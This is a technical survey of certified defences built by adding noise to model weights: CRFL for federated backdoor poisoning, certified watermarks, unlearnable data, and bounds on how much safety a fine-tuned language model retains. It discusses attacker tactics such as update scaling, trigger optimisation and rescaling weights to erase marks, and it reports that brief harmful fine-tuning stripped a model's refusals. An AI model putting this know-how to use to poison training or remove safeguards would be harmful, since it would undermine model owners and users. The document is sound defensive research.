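So a correct proof can recover the published figure and also cover the false labels at a somewhat smaller radius. Every row uses a bound of 3 on the length of the weights during the attacker's training. But the length could reach about 3.4, because the attacker starts from weights that already contain noise and the server clips only at the end of the round. This would reduce the last two radii by about 12%.

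### Numbers that the attacker chooses

Even the repaired radius depends on quantities that the server cannot see or control. An attacker who scales its update by 100 instead of 10 cuts the radius to a tenth, and poisoning half of each batch instead of a twentieth has the same effect. The certificate therefore guarantees the answer only if the attack stays within the limits assumed in the formula. The radius can also be small. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that under its attack *CRFL* certified no test input for a pattern longer than 0.0035, and *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) found that adding enough noise to cover its pattern greatly reduced accuracy.

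The server controls how much weight it gives each client, and Zhou and colleagues use this to extend *CRFL*. They give less weight to clients whose updates are suspiciously similar to one another, and replace the average with a weighted geometric median, a centre that a few extreme updates cannot move far. They keep the clipping, the noise and the single round of scaled updates, and report a larger certified radius.

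Xie and colleagues obtained much larger radii when a robust aggregation rule gave the attacker a tiny share. But in their proof the honest clients' updates cancel, which requires each client's share to be the same in the clean and poisoned runs. If a rule sets the shares based on the updates, an attacker's update can also change the honest clients' shares. A proof for such a rule has to bound this effect too.

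Limiting the length of each client's update would be simpler, and the federated method in the 2022 privacy paper already does this. Suppose the server shortens any update longer than C to length C. A client with share a can then move the shared weights by at most 2aC from where an honest update would have taken them, whatever it does to its data, labels or scaling. With a = 1/20 and C = 0.24, this change is at most 0.024. The half-space certificate with the exact binomial bound gives a radius of 0.0246 for a unanimous vote, so such a vote would certify the answer against any update from one client in one round. With C = 0.08, even the earlier vote of 830 to 120 would be enough.

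The same-randomness argument still works as long as the limit does not shorten honest updates after the attack, since shortening them could push the two runs apart. In the MNIST experiment, 30 steps at a rate of 0.001 reach the limit of 0.24 only if the gradients have an average length of at least 8. The largest possible length for a typical digit is about 13, so honest clients would rarely reach the limit. This version also removes the odd comparison with a clean run in which one client has ten times its normal influence.

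### Deep networks

All of these guarantees for a single run require a convex loss, and the loss of a network with even one hidden layer is generally not convex. The experiments in *CRFL* use only logistic regression, whose loss is convex.

If the loss is smooth but not convex, each gradient step can multiply the distance between two runs by up to 1 + ηβ, as Hardt and colleagues show. With η = 0.001 and β = 10, each step can add 1%. This hardly matters within the attack round, where 30 steps can do as much damage as about 35 would with a convex loss. But 50 later rounds of 30 steps each could multiply the distance by three million. The same-randomness certificate would then be useful only for an attack in or very near the last round. Networks with ReLU units do not satisfy the smoothness assumption, because their gradient can jump.

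Hardt and colleagues obtain a useful bound for non-convex losses for two reasons. Their learning rate falls in proportion to 1/t, so later steps can separate the runs only slowly. They also assume that training reaches the one altered example at a random time, usually after the rate has fallen. A server could adopt the falling learning rate, but an attacker chooses when to attack and can do so early, while the rate is still high.

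The shrinking factor in *CRFL*, by contrast, needs no assumption about the loss, since it depends only on clipping and noise. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) use the same mechanism to remove the influence of particular training data from a finished model. They continue training on the remaining data, clipping the weights and adding noise after each step. They guarantee that any outcome is at most e^ε times as likely as if the model had never seen the deleted data, apart from a small extra probability that shrinks with each noisy step. For ε = 0, it shrinks at a rate of exactly 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1.

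As in *CRFL*, the noise has to be comparable to the clipping limit. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) lists example settings for this method. With a limit of 0.2 and noise of 0.1, the method takes 40 noisy steps to reach ε = 1. With a limit of 0.225 and noise of 0.001, the guarantee after 4,041 steps is ε = 100,000, which is too weak to rule anything out. The ratio of limit to noise in that setting is 225, and in *CRFL*'s MNIST experiment it is 300.

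Noise on this scale badly damages a network. Koloskova and colleagues tested models with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights. In one CIFAR-10 run, using a variant that clips the gradients during training, 30 noisy steps reduced accuracy to almost zero. Ordinary training on the remaining data then restored it, and within about one pass through the data the model was ahead of one retrained from scratch. This further training does not weaken the guarantee, because it never uses the deleted data. Koloskova and colleagues warn that the method becomes harder to apply as the number of weights grows. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) reports that further training often fails to restore all the lost accuracy, and proposes adding the noise to one block of weights at a time.

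A federated server could use such a burst of noisy rounds after a suspected attack, as long as the remaining clients were honest. This would give a guarantee about the distribution of models that training might produce, without requiring a convex loss, but it would not certify a vote among noisy copies of a single trained model.

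## What tests of the federated defence found

Xie and colleagues tested their defence, CRFL, on logistic regression, where its proof applies. Later researchers used the same combination of clipping, noise and voting on deep networks, which the certificate does not cover, so their tests can show only whether the method stops attacks in practice.

### Certified rate and certified accuracy

Xie and colleagues tested the defence on MNIST, EMNIST (which adds handwritten letters to the digits) and loan records from the US lender Lending Club, where the task is to predict a loan's status. In the images, the attacker's pattern is a small group of pixels and the target class is the digit 0. In the loan records, the attacker raises two features that count overdue accounts. The pattern always has a length of 0.1.

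With the standard 1,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, Xie and colleagues report two scores at each radius r, measured in training inputs:

- The certified rate is the fraction of test inputs with a certified radius of at least r, whether or not the answer is right.
- The certified accuracy counts only those inputs whose answer is also right.

Suppose 90% of inputs have a radius of at least 1, and 85% of all inputs both have such a radius and are classified correctly. The certified rate is then 90% and the certified accuracy is 85%. The 5% difference consists of mistakes that a model trained without the backdoor would also make. The certified rate therefore measures agreement with the clean model, including agreement on wrong answers, which certified accuracy leaves out.

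### Why every curve falls to zero

In the paper's plots, each curve drops to zero at a single radius. Within one experiment, p_A and p_B are the only quantities in the radius formula that differ between test inputs. With 1,000 copies, a unanimous vote gives their best possible values, 0.941 and 0.059, so no input can have a larger radius than one with a unanimous vote.

The last row of the table gives this largest radius for the standard settings, calculated from the published formula assuming all clients have equal weight. The values for the two image datasets are too large, because the formula treats every image as having a length of at most 1.

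| | Loans | MNIST | EMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 9 | 10 | 47 |
| Training examples | 1,446,827 | 60,000 | 697,932 |
| Clients | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Round of the attack | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Attacker's training steps | 143 | 30 | 70 |
| Scaling of the attacker's update | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Poisoned share of each batch | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Largest possible radius | 0.52 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The loan figure is the least certain because the paper describes 51 clients, one for each state, but lists only 20 in its settings. With 51 equal clients, the largest radius would be 1.3.

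Xie and colleagues then changed one factor at a time. Certified radii shrank with more attackers, a larger poisoned share or stronger scaling, and grew with more clients, more training noise or more noisy copies. These trends all follow from the formula without training a model, as these calculated values for MNIST show.

| Change to the standard MNIST setting | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|
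| None | 2.0 |
| Two attackers instead of one | 1.0 |
| 10% of each batch poisoned instead of 5% | 1.0 |
| Update scaled by 100 instead of 10 | 0.20 |
| 40 clients instead of 20 | 4.0 |
| Training noise of 0.02 instead of 0.01 | 4.0 |
| 100 noisy copies instead of 1,000 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 noisy copies instead of 1,000 | 2.6 |

The largest radii came from RFA, an aggregation rule based on the geometric median, which gives outlying updates very little weight. These radii are not guarantees, because the published proof does not cover such rules. If RFA cut the attacker's share from 1/20 to below about 1/280, the formula would give a radius above 28. No two MNIST images are more than 28 apart, so the certificate would appear to cover every possible pattern.

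The effect of training noise is also partly an artefact of the formula for the published radius. That radius is proportional to the noise in the attack round, but the noise in the voting copies is set separately and stayed at 0.01 in the standard setup. Doubling only the training noise therefore doubles the published radius even if the votes stay the same. Under the repaired proof, training noise would affect the radius only by changing the votes.

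### What the experiments measured

The height of each curve is a real measurement, because it depends on how many inputs the model gets right and how strongly the noisy copies agree. Voting at σ = 0.01 hardly reduced accuracy compared with the single trained model, but heavy training noise did, so the largest radii came with low certified accuracy. Longer training raised certified accuracy, which Xie and colleagues attribute to a better model with wider vote margins.

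They also compared the weights of a poisoned MNIST model with those of a model trained on clean data. After an attack in round 20, 40 or 60, the distance between the two sets of weights shrank as clean training continued. This is consistent with the repaired proof, but it does not show that the published proof's shrinking factor applies to a single training run.

In another test, two attackers scaled their updates by 100 and attacked in rounds ranging from 10 to 44. The timing made little difference to the certified radius. However, even a unanimous vote could certify a radius of only about 0.055, roughly half the length of the pattern the attackers used, so the certificate did not cover the simulated attack.

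The experiments give little evidence on whether CRFL stops a backdoor that would otherwise work. When Xie and colleagues added the backdoor pattern to test inputs and kept the correct labels, certified accuracy was similar to that on clean inputs. But they don't report the attack success rate, with or without the defence, which is the share of inputs with the pattern that the model assigns to the attacker's class.

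The attack was probably weak to begin with. In logistic regression, adding a pattern of length 0.1 to a test input changes the gap between two classes' scores by at most 0.1 × √2 times the length of the weights, whatever the attacker does in training. For weights of length 3, the change is at most 0.42, enough to change the answer only where the two scores were already close.

### Backdoors in deep networks

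*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* tested the defence on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and on ResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Four of the 20 clients were malicious and could attack whenever the server selected them. They adjusted their trigger pattern during training to suit the network.

At σ = 0.001, this attack succeeded almost every time on both datasets. Two older attacks failed on Tiny-ImageNet at the same noise level. But they also failed there against several defences that add no noise, and one failed even against plain averaging, so their failure is weak evidence that the noise helped.

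The paper also used CRFL to test which parts of the new attack mattered. After 50 rounds, training on poisoned data alone succeeded on 87% of CIFAR-10 images and 51% of Tiny-ImageNet images. The full attack succeeded on 99% of images in both datasets.

More noise stopped the attack in most rounds but cut the model's accuracy by nearly half compared with plain averaging. Plain averaging reached 71.7% on CIFAR-10 and 37.8% on Tiny-ImageNet, so the defended models were probably not far above 36% and 19%. The paper still recommends CRFL, along with the aggregation rule Bulyan, where accuracy is already ample or matters less.

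Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 17 defences in *SoK*, the larger benchmark. They trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and averaged the results over seven data-poisoning attacks, two training algorithms, and even and uneven divisions of the data.

| Server's method | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 76.7% | 89.6% |
| CRFL | 76.0% | 88.3% |
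| Clipping each client's update | 75.6% | 91.5% |
| FLAME | 22.2% | 95.3% |

On average, CRFL barely changed the attack success rate. Across the four settings, the rate ranged from 7.6 percentage points below plain averaging's to 3.8 points above it. FLAME also clips and adds noise, but it first groups the updates by direction and discards those outside the main group. Several methods that add no noise, including Bulyan at 27.8%, also did far better than CRFL. In this benchmark, rejecting suspicious updates seems to have mattered much more than adding noise to the weights.

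Clipping alone also did poorly in *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark of federated learning without a central server. The benchmark did not include CRFL, but the weakest defence it tested relied on clipping and had an average attack success rate of 68.5%.

### Attacks on overall accuracy

Other tests used untargeted attacks, which are meant to ruin the model's accuracy rather than plant a backdoor. CRFL's certificate was not designed for these attacks, but the tests show how clipping and noise affect the training of a deep network. Zhang and colleagues tested eight such attacks and found that CRFL raised average accuracy on MNIST from 62.4% to 68.9% but lowered it on CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18, from 57.2% to 51.4%. Clipping each client's update gave higher accuracy than CRFL on both datasets, 77.9% on MNIST and 65.4% on CIFAR-10.

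In *FedGraM*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared their own defence with several baselines, including CRFL. In their main setting, 500 clients trained ResNet-8, a small image classifier, and a tenth of them were malicious. On CIFAR-10 they tried seven attacks, each with three ways of dividing the data. In 19 of the 21 cases, CRFL's accuracy was within about three percentage points of plain averaging's.

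Results varied much more in tests with the larger ResNet-18 and 50 clients, all of which took part in every round. CRFL scored 10 to 21 points lower than plain averaging on CIFAR-10 under the Fang attack. Under the MinSum attack, it did far better than plain averaging, raising accuracy from 13% to 83% when the classes were spread most evenly among the clients.

Against MinSum, CRFL reached 95.5% accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with the most even division of the data and 94.6% with the most uneven, but only 22.3% with the division in between. A model that always answers "1" scores about 19.6%. CRFL was probably close to the point of collapse, where small differences between runs decide the outcome. Wu and colleagues recorded the highest accuracy reached at any time during training, so a high score may belong to a model that an attack later ruined.

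### Problems of implementation

Some poor results for noisy defences may come from faulty implementations. *SoK* (2026), a study of backdoors that several clients plant together, reports such a failure with FLAME. In all 20 of the study's first FLAME runs with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the model's outputs stopped being finite numbers within eight rounds.

The likely cause was batch normalisation. An implementation can easily clip the stored means and variances and add noise to them as if they were weights. In a test with another network, VGG-11, the researchers found negative stored variances after 14 rounds of clipping and noise, although a variance cannot be negative. After they excluded the stored statistics from the defence, their CIFAR-10 runs finished normally. An implementation of CRFL would need the same precaution.

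The clipping limit does not carry over to larger networks either. The weights of a ResNet-18 have a total length of roughly 100 under a common initialisation rule. If the server clipped them to 3, the limit in round 10 on MNIST, noise at σ = 0.01 would be about 11 times as long as the weights. In the MNIST model, the noise was less than a third as long as the limit. Applying the method to a deep network therefore requires a new limit and a new noise level, with no guidance from the theory on which values would stop an attack.

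### Failure of the defence, or an unfair test?

None of these results contradicts the certificate, which requires a convex loss and a single round of attack. The tests on deep networks used a non-convex loss, and the strongest attack also ran for more than one round. Because the loss is not convex, a certified radius computed for a deep network from the published formula is meaningless. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* raised the noise until this radius covered the attacker's pattern, but this did not guarantee protection.

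There is also good evidence that some tests used too little noise. The noise level of 0.001 is a tenth of the level in CRFL's own experiments. On a ResNet-18, this noise has a length of about 3.3, or 3% of the length of the initial weights, compared with about 30% of the clipping limit in the MNIST model. Zhang and colleagues' MNIST results fit this explanation. CRFL changed accuracy and attack success by only about one point each, as one would expect if the noise were too light to have much effect.

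Only one study raised the noise far enough to stop a strong backdoor, and its model lost nearly half of its accuracy. No test here found a noise level at which a deep network both resisted that attack and remained accurate. Better clipping limits, correct handling of batch normalisation or training that prepares the network for noise might make both possible, but nobody has yet shown this for CRFL.

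The deep-network tests are good evidence that clipping, noise and voting, as researchers have run them so far, do not protect a deep network from a determined backdoor attacker without unacceptable drawbacks. They are not evidence against the certificate for logistic regression, because they fell outside the theorem's assumptions and at least one used very little noise. Methods that reject suspicious updates would currently protect a server better, although they have no certificate of this kind and can also fail. In *BackDFL*, the strongest attack succeeded more than two-thirds of the time against every defence on CIFAR-10, including FLAME.

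## Certifying a property of every model near a given one

In federated learning, the hard step is bounding how far poisoned data can move the weights. That step is unnecessary when an attacker changes the weights directly, as a thief does when altering a stolen network. A certificate in weight space covers every change up to its radius, whatever training or editing produced it. Researchers have used this mainly to show that a stolen network still carries its owner's watermark.

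### The median of the noisy copies

An owner claims that a suspect network is a copy of their own if it reproduces enough of the odd labels in the trigger set. Bansal and colleagues measure this by the median trigger-set accuracy of 10,000 noisy copies of the suspect. The percentile theorem then gives a lower bound on this median that holds for every network within a given distance of the owner's.

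The table shows the guaranteed trigger-set accuracy for ResNet-18 at σ = 1. The CIFAR-10 trigger images were photographs with added text, photographs with added noise, or images from an unrelated dataset.

| Distance in weights | CIFAR-10, text | CIFAR-10, noise | CIFAR-10, unrelated | MNIST, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| 0.8 | 93% | 100% | 97% | 3% |
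| 1.0 | 51% | 47% | 35% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An owner can make a convincing claim with less than 100% accuracy on the trigger set. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 networks independently on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a trigger set of 100 images. None scored above 16% by the median method. If the owner sets the threshold at 20%, the certificates in the table prove ownership at a distance of 1.0 but not at 1.2. At σ = 1.2, the guarantee for the text images is still 24% at a distance of 1.4.

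The threshold depends on the trigger set. Bansal and colleagues assume that an unrelated network would do worse than chance on it, which is reasonable for dog pictures labelled "cat" but false for pictures with their true labels. The certificate guarantees only that the accuracy survives, so the owner has to show separately that high accuracy is evidence of copying.

### A separate vote on each trigger image

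In *IPCert*, the method of Jiang and colleagues, the noisy copies instead vote on each trigger image, and the score is the fraction of images whose winning class matches the owner's label. Each vote has a certified radius in weight space, computed from p_A and p_B. The certified matching rate at a distance r is the fraction of images whose winning class matches the owner's label and whose radius is above r.

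Voting can certify more than the median method because mistakes are outvoted when different copies make them on different images. Suppose r = σ and all copies that mislabel a given image give it the same wrong label. Ignoring sampling error, an image then passes if more than 84.1% of the copies label it correctly. The median method guarantees the accuracy of the copy ranked at the 15.9th percentile. The table gives both results for a trigger set of 100 images.

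| How the copies fail | Guarantee from separate votes | Guarantee for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Each image fails in its own random 10% of copies | 100% | 87% |
| A fifth of the copies each fail on a different half of the images | 100% | 50% |
| Each image fails in its own random 20% of copies | 0% | 76% |

In the first two rows, every image has 90% of the votes and passes easily, while the median method counts copies that each get several images wrong. In the third row, every image has only 80% of the votes, so none passes, though almost every copy labels most of the images correctly. The third row is a counterexample to Jiang and colleagues' claim that majority voting is "intrinsically more robust" than the median.

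Voting did better than the median in the watermark experiments. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, voting certified every trigger label up to a distance of 1.25, whereas with the median a large fraction of the labels could be wrong beyond 0.75. Voting did not make false claims more likely, since the 50 independent networks scored at most 15%. The training settings differed from those of Bansal and colleagues, so the comparison holds only within this experiment.

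Jiang and colleagues also certify fingerprints, which need no special training. The owner searches for inputs close to the boundary between two of the trained network's classes and records the network's answers. An unrelated network is unlikely to give the same answers. For fingerprints, voting and the median gave similar guarantees. Because these networks are trained without noise, no fingerprint can have a certified radius above about 0.03.

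### How far real changes move the weights

The next table compares these radii with the sizes of changes that a thief might make to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. In distillation, the thief trains the stolen network further on labels from the original network. Bansal and colleagues measured the distances for one and ten epochs, and Jiang and colleagues measured those for 50 epochs and for the deliberate change.

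| Change to the network | Distance in weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest distance with every label certified, by separate votes | 1.25 | all labels guaranteed |
| Deliberate change aimed at the mark | 2 | almost no labels left, accuracy maintained |
| Fine-tuning for 1 epoch, learning rate 0.0001 | 2.9 | |
| Fine-tuning for 10 epochs, learning rate 0.0001 | 8.5 | |
| Distillation for 50 epochs | 15.1 | 80% of labels left, accuracy 93% |
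| Fine-tuning for 50 epochs | 15.8 | 61% of labels left, accuracy 92% |
| Fine-tuning for 1 epoch, learning rate 0.001 | 19.9 | |
| Fine-tuning for 10 epochs, learning rate 0.001 | 45.7 | |

The results for the deliberate change and the 50-epoch attacks come from networks trained without noise, so they do not measure how well a certified mark would resist. But ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights about eight times as far as the deliberate attack and left most of the mark in place, which shows how much the direction of a change matters. A certificate has to hold in the worst direction, so its radius is far smaller than most real changes to the weights.

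Bansal and colleagues estimate that an attacker leaves the certified ball within 0.03 to 0.3 of an epoch, but it probably happens sooner. They fine-tuned with the Adam optimiser, whose first step moves almost every weight by the learning rate. In a ResNet-18, which has 11 million weights, that step covers a distance of about 0.33 at the lower of their two learning rates and 3.3 at the higher. A single step at the higher rate would therefore go beyond every radius in their paper.

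### Is a small ball worth defending?

Bansal and colleagues concede that it is not completely realistic to assume an attacker can change the weights only slightly. They justify the assumption by starting from the ideal guarantee, which would cover every altered network that still works about as well as the original. Nobody can describe that set of networks exactly, so they certify a smaller set inside it. A watermark that does not survive throughout the smaller set would not survive throughout the larger one either.

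They also argue that how far the weights move is a fair measure of an attacker's effort. In their tests, attacks that used higher learning rates, or true labels instead of the stolen network's own answers, were stronger and also moved the weights further. The argument holds for ordinary training, but the deliberate change of length 2 is a clear exception.

Their third argument is that certifying a radius larger than 1.8 is meaningless, because a change of that length can reduce the network to guessing. But this shows only that some networks within 1.8 of the original are useless. Fine-tuned networks with 92% accuracy are about 16 away from it, and a certificate that covered them would be very valuable.

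A more basic objection is that the certified test requires the suspect's weights, and an owner who has those can compare them with the original's. The ResNet-18s that Wang and colleagues trained from different random starting points were about 33 apart, so a suspect within 1.25 of the owner's network is almost certainly a copy. The certificate guarantees the mark only within that smaller distance, where the owner could already identify a copy without a trigger set.

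A trigger set is still useful if the examiner cannot see the original weights. Its main advantage, however, is that the mark may survive well beyond the certified radius, where distance is weaker evidence. Whether it does has to be tested experimentally.

### Marks outside the certified ball

Bansal and colleagues attacked their watermarked networks for 50 epochs, then measured trigger-set accuracy using the certified median over noisy copies and using a single run of the network without noise. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, with an ordinary watermark trained without noise for comparison.

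| Attack, with learning rate | Ordinary mark | Certified mark, tested without noise | Certified mark, median of noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 0.0001 | 17% | 9% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning, 0.001 | 14% | 11% | 100% |
| Distillation on the top class, 0.001 | 30% | 81% | 100% |
| Distillation with a penalty on the weights, 0.1 | 8% | 27% | 0% |

The median stayed at 100% even after fine-tuning had moved the weights more than 45 times the distance at which the certificate guarantees even half of the labels. This is not very surprising, because if the noise is unscaled, its length is about 3,300, and a change of 45 in a direction unrelated to the mark hardly alters the noisy copies. In the test without noise, the certified mark survived fine-tuning no better than the ordinary one, so an owner who can only query the suspect model gains little against this attack.

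The penalty on the weights erased the mark from the noisy copies on all three datasets. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have moved the weights further. The penalty also shrinks the weights, and noise of a fixed size does more damage to small weights.

A thief could exploit this without any training, because batch normalisation lets them divide a layer's weights by 100 without changing the classifier's predictions. Noise at σ = 1 would then be 100 times as large relative to those weights, and the noisy copies would probably lose the mark. The certificate would remain valid, because the rescaled weights would be outside the ball it covers.

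Retraining only the last layer, one of the additional attacks in the paper's appendix, had a similar effect. It reduced the median to 0% in 32 seconds, while the network without noise still gave all the trigger labels. This is probably because normal training gives the last layer small weights, which the noise overwhelms.

The owner could counter rescaling by undoing it before adding noise. An examiner who knows the norm of each layer's weights in the original can scale the suspect's layers to match. An examiner who has the full original weights can also put the hidden neurons back in their original order. The certificate then applies to the distance that remains after these steps.

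Testing for the mark both with and without noise also helps. Some of the 11 additional attacks defeated one test in under two minutes, but none defeated both within an hour while keeping the network's accuracy above 82%. Training a new network takes roughly the same hour.

Another way to deal with large changes is to reverse part of them. In *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning weakens watermarks, but that retraining on the owner's original data can restore them, even without trigger images. For some kinds of trigger image, accuracy returned to as much as 100%. They explain that if fine-tuning has not moved the weights too far, the weights are still in the same valley of the training loss, and retraining on the original data moves them back towards its minimum.

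The owner can use this method only if the suspect service lets customers fine-tune its model or an impartial examiner has access to the weights. It restores the mark only if the weights have not changed greatly. Ngo and colleagues also suggest that licensed users mix some of the original data into their own fine-tuning, which weakens the mark less and keeps the trigger set secret. Neither method has a certificate. If retraining brought the weights back inside the certified ball, the guarantee would apply again, but this seems unlikely because the ball is so small.

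### Other distances and larger models

An ℓ2 certificate gives weak protection against an attacker who changes every weight slightly. Wang and colleagues cite several papers that found this problem for input smoothing. In those results, the largest certifiable radius for every ℓp distance with p above 2 shrinks as the number of dimensions grows.

*Dimension-Independent Certified Neural Network Watermarks via Mollifier Smoothing* offers a certificate whose radius does not shrink in this way for any p from 1 to infinity. A mollifier is a smooth weighting function used to average a jagged function over a small neighbourhood. The method uses one to average the network's behaviour over nearby weights, and approximates the result using the theory of partial differential equations instead of drawing thousands of noisy copies.

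The known limit applies to certificates that use only vote shares, so a radius that avoids this limit must use more information about the network or a further assumption about it. The approximation also needs an error bound, which would serve the same purpose as α does for sampled votes. Without that bound, the guarantee is only as reliable as the approximation.

*Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the newest certified mark to Stable Diffusion v1.4, which generates images from written descriptions. A generator does not assign classes, so the owner keeps an unmarked copy of the model as a private classifier. The owner then trains the marked model to draw cats and dogs that look normal to people but that the private classifier misclassifies. The mark needs no unusual trigger words, which makes it harder to detect.

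The examiner makes noisy copies of the suspect model, generates pictures with each, and measures the share that the private classifier assigns to the target class. If this share is significantly higher than for an unmarked reference model, the examiner treats the suspect as a copy.

Qi and colleagues certify the average share using the whole distribution of scores among the noisy copies. For each threshold s, they apply the half-space bound to the probability that a copy scores at least s. Suppose 97.7% of the copies score at least 0.75. After a change of length σ, at least Φ(2 − 1) = 84.1% of them still do, so the average is at least 0.75 × 0.841 = 0.63. If we knew only that the average was 0.80 before the change, we could guarantee no more than 0.44.

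The method also gives each layer its own noise level. A short trial run of fine-tuning shows which layers change most, and these receive more noise so that the certificate covers larger changes there. The table compares this with spreading the same total noise evenly across layers. The certified radius in weights is measured in units of the base noise level, which averages 0.01.

| Noise relative to the base level | Radius, noise set by layer | Radius, even noise | Marks verified, set by layer | Marks verified, even noise |
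|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.48 | 0.81 | 100% | 81% |
| 1.2 | 1.68 | 0.45 | 94% | 65% |
| 1.4 | 1.43 | 0 | 85% | 39% |

These radii are tiny in plain distance. If every layer had noise of 0.01, a radius of 1.48 would be a distance of 0.015. One attack searched for the most damaging change of length 0.8, more than fifty times that distance. The examiner still detected the mark at least 96.5% of the time, at a false alarm rate of one in a million, while the older marks failed completely.

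The methods differed much less under ordinary fine-tuning. After 2,000 steps on four datasets, detection rates were 99.1% to 100% for *Cert-LAS* and 98.4% to 99.5% for SleeperMark, an older mark without a certificate. In these experiments, smoothing helped mainly against an attacker who knows how to target the mark.

### Bounding accuracy from above

A certificate can also put an upper bound on how well nearby networks perform. In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, Wang and colleagues consider someone who wants to publish photographs without letting others train a useful classifier on them. The publisher adds a faint pattern to the images of each class. A network trained on these images learns to recognise the patterns and does badly on images without them.

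Existing methods of this kind come with only test results. To obtain a guarantee, the publisher trains a surrogate, a stand-in for the unauthorised classifier, on the altered images. Let ŵ be its weights and A(w) the accuracy on normal test images of a network with weights w. For a probability q and a distance η, the certified (q, η)-learnability is the smallest accuracy t for which

P[A(ŵ + ε) ≤ t] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ), with ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

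If a very large fraction of the surrogate's noisy copies, given by the right-hand side, have an accuracy of at most t, then for any weights w′ within η of ŵ, a noisy copy of w′ has an accuracy of at most t with probability at least q.

This follows from the half-space bound. Moving the centre of the noise by at most η lowers the probability on the right-hand side to no less than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ − η/σ) = q.

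For q = 0.9, σ = 0.25 and η = 0.25, the required fraction is 98.9%. With 1,000 noisy copies and 99% confidence, the bound is about the fourth-highest accuracy among the copies. At η = 0.3 the bound is the highest accuracy, and at larger distances the procedure soon has to abstain. Wang and colleagues reach η = 1 by raising σ to 0.8.

The table gives their results for q = 0.9, with images and surrogate optimised together under weight noise. The last column is the accuracy of guessing.

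| Dataset | η = 0.1, σ = 0.25 | η = 0.3, σ = 0.25 | η = 1, σ = 0.8 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.1% | 13.6% | 13.7% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1% |

Wang and colleagues adjusted these figures to offset differences in accuracy between surrogates, so they are more useful for comparing methods than as exact bounds. Optimising the images under weight noise improved the result only modestly. On CIFAR-10 at η = 1, the bound was 15.2% without this step.

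The bound holds for one particular test set. Adding a margin from Hoeffding's inequality extends it to new images from the same source. For 5,000 test images, 1,000 noisy copies and a 1% chance of error, the paper's general formula gives a margin of 3.5 percentage points. Its worked example gives 5 because it omits a factor of two. The paper also reports a bound of 61% at η = 1 for a small text classifier on the SST-2 film reviews.

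### Why the bound does not stop an unauthorised classifier

The certificate is mathematically correct, but it covers noisy copies, and someone who trains a classifier without permission has no reason to add noise to it. A network without noise that lies within η of the surrogate can be far more accurate than t.

Wang and colleagues showed how large this difference can be by fine-tuning networks on 20% of the normal training images while limiting how far the weights could move. One surrogate, trained on altered images without weight noise, had a certified bound of 9.0% on CIFAR-10 at η = 1. Fine-tuning it within a distance of 2 raised its accuracy to nearly 60%, and fine-tuning on the test images, to find the best attainable result, raised it above 85%. The certified bound was low because noise made the copies classify badly, including those that would otherwise have classified well.

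Training a surrogate with noise makes the certificate more informative, because the surrogate's noisy copies still work. Fine-tuning raised this surrogate's accuracy to only 13.0%, or 15.3% at best. But an unauthorised user would train normally. For classifiers trained normally on the new altered images, fine-tuning raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 12% to 72%, compared with 79% for an older protection method. Most of the recovery occurred within a distance of 1.

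The certified region is also centred on a network that the attacker never sees. A watermark certificate is centred on the owner's weights, which is where a thief starts, but someone who downloads published photographs starts training from random weights and reaches different weights. The largest η in the paper is 1, while the distance between separately trained networks is 33.

Wang and colleagues count such networks as covered because the noise is spread so widely. But the theorem describes the accuracy of most random draws, whereas training selects weights for their accuracy. Training can therefore easily produce exceptions that noise almost never would.

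The altered images may still be useful, because in these tests they made recovery somewhat harder than the older method did, even for ordinary classifiers. That result is empirical, and the certificate does not bound what an unauthorised user can achieve by training from scratch.

### Language models

The same theorem applies to a language model's average score on a test. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, use it to ask how much ability or safety training a model can lose when someone fine-tunes it. If the noisy copies have an average score of p, between 0 and 1, then after any change to the weights of length ‖δ‖ their average score is at least

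Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

The bound makes no assumption about the data or the training method, so it covers malicious fine-tuning as well.

For Qwen2.5-7B, a model with more than seven billion weights, Chen and colleagues established an average safety score of at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003. The test is whether the model avoids harmful answers to a set of dangerous requests. The guaranteed score falls to 0.61 after a change of length 0.003 in the weights, and to 0.5 after a change of 0.0038. The first step of Adam at a learning rate of 0.00001 would move the weights by more than 0.8, over 200 times as far, and the guaranteed score would then be practically zero.

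Chen and colleagues call the guarantee loose, and their experiments show why no simple refinement would make it strong. Random noise left the model's scores unchanged up to a certain level and then destroyed them, a pattern they call a basin. With 99% confidence, more than 90% of random directions left the safety score intact at a noise level of 0.01. But moving the weights even a small fraction of that distance in the worst direction ruined every ability they tested. Malicious fine-tuning can find harmful directions quickly. Ten steps on harmful examples were enough to make the model start its answers with "Sure, here is", though its scores in mathematics and coding held up.

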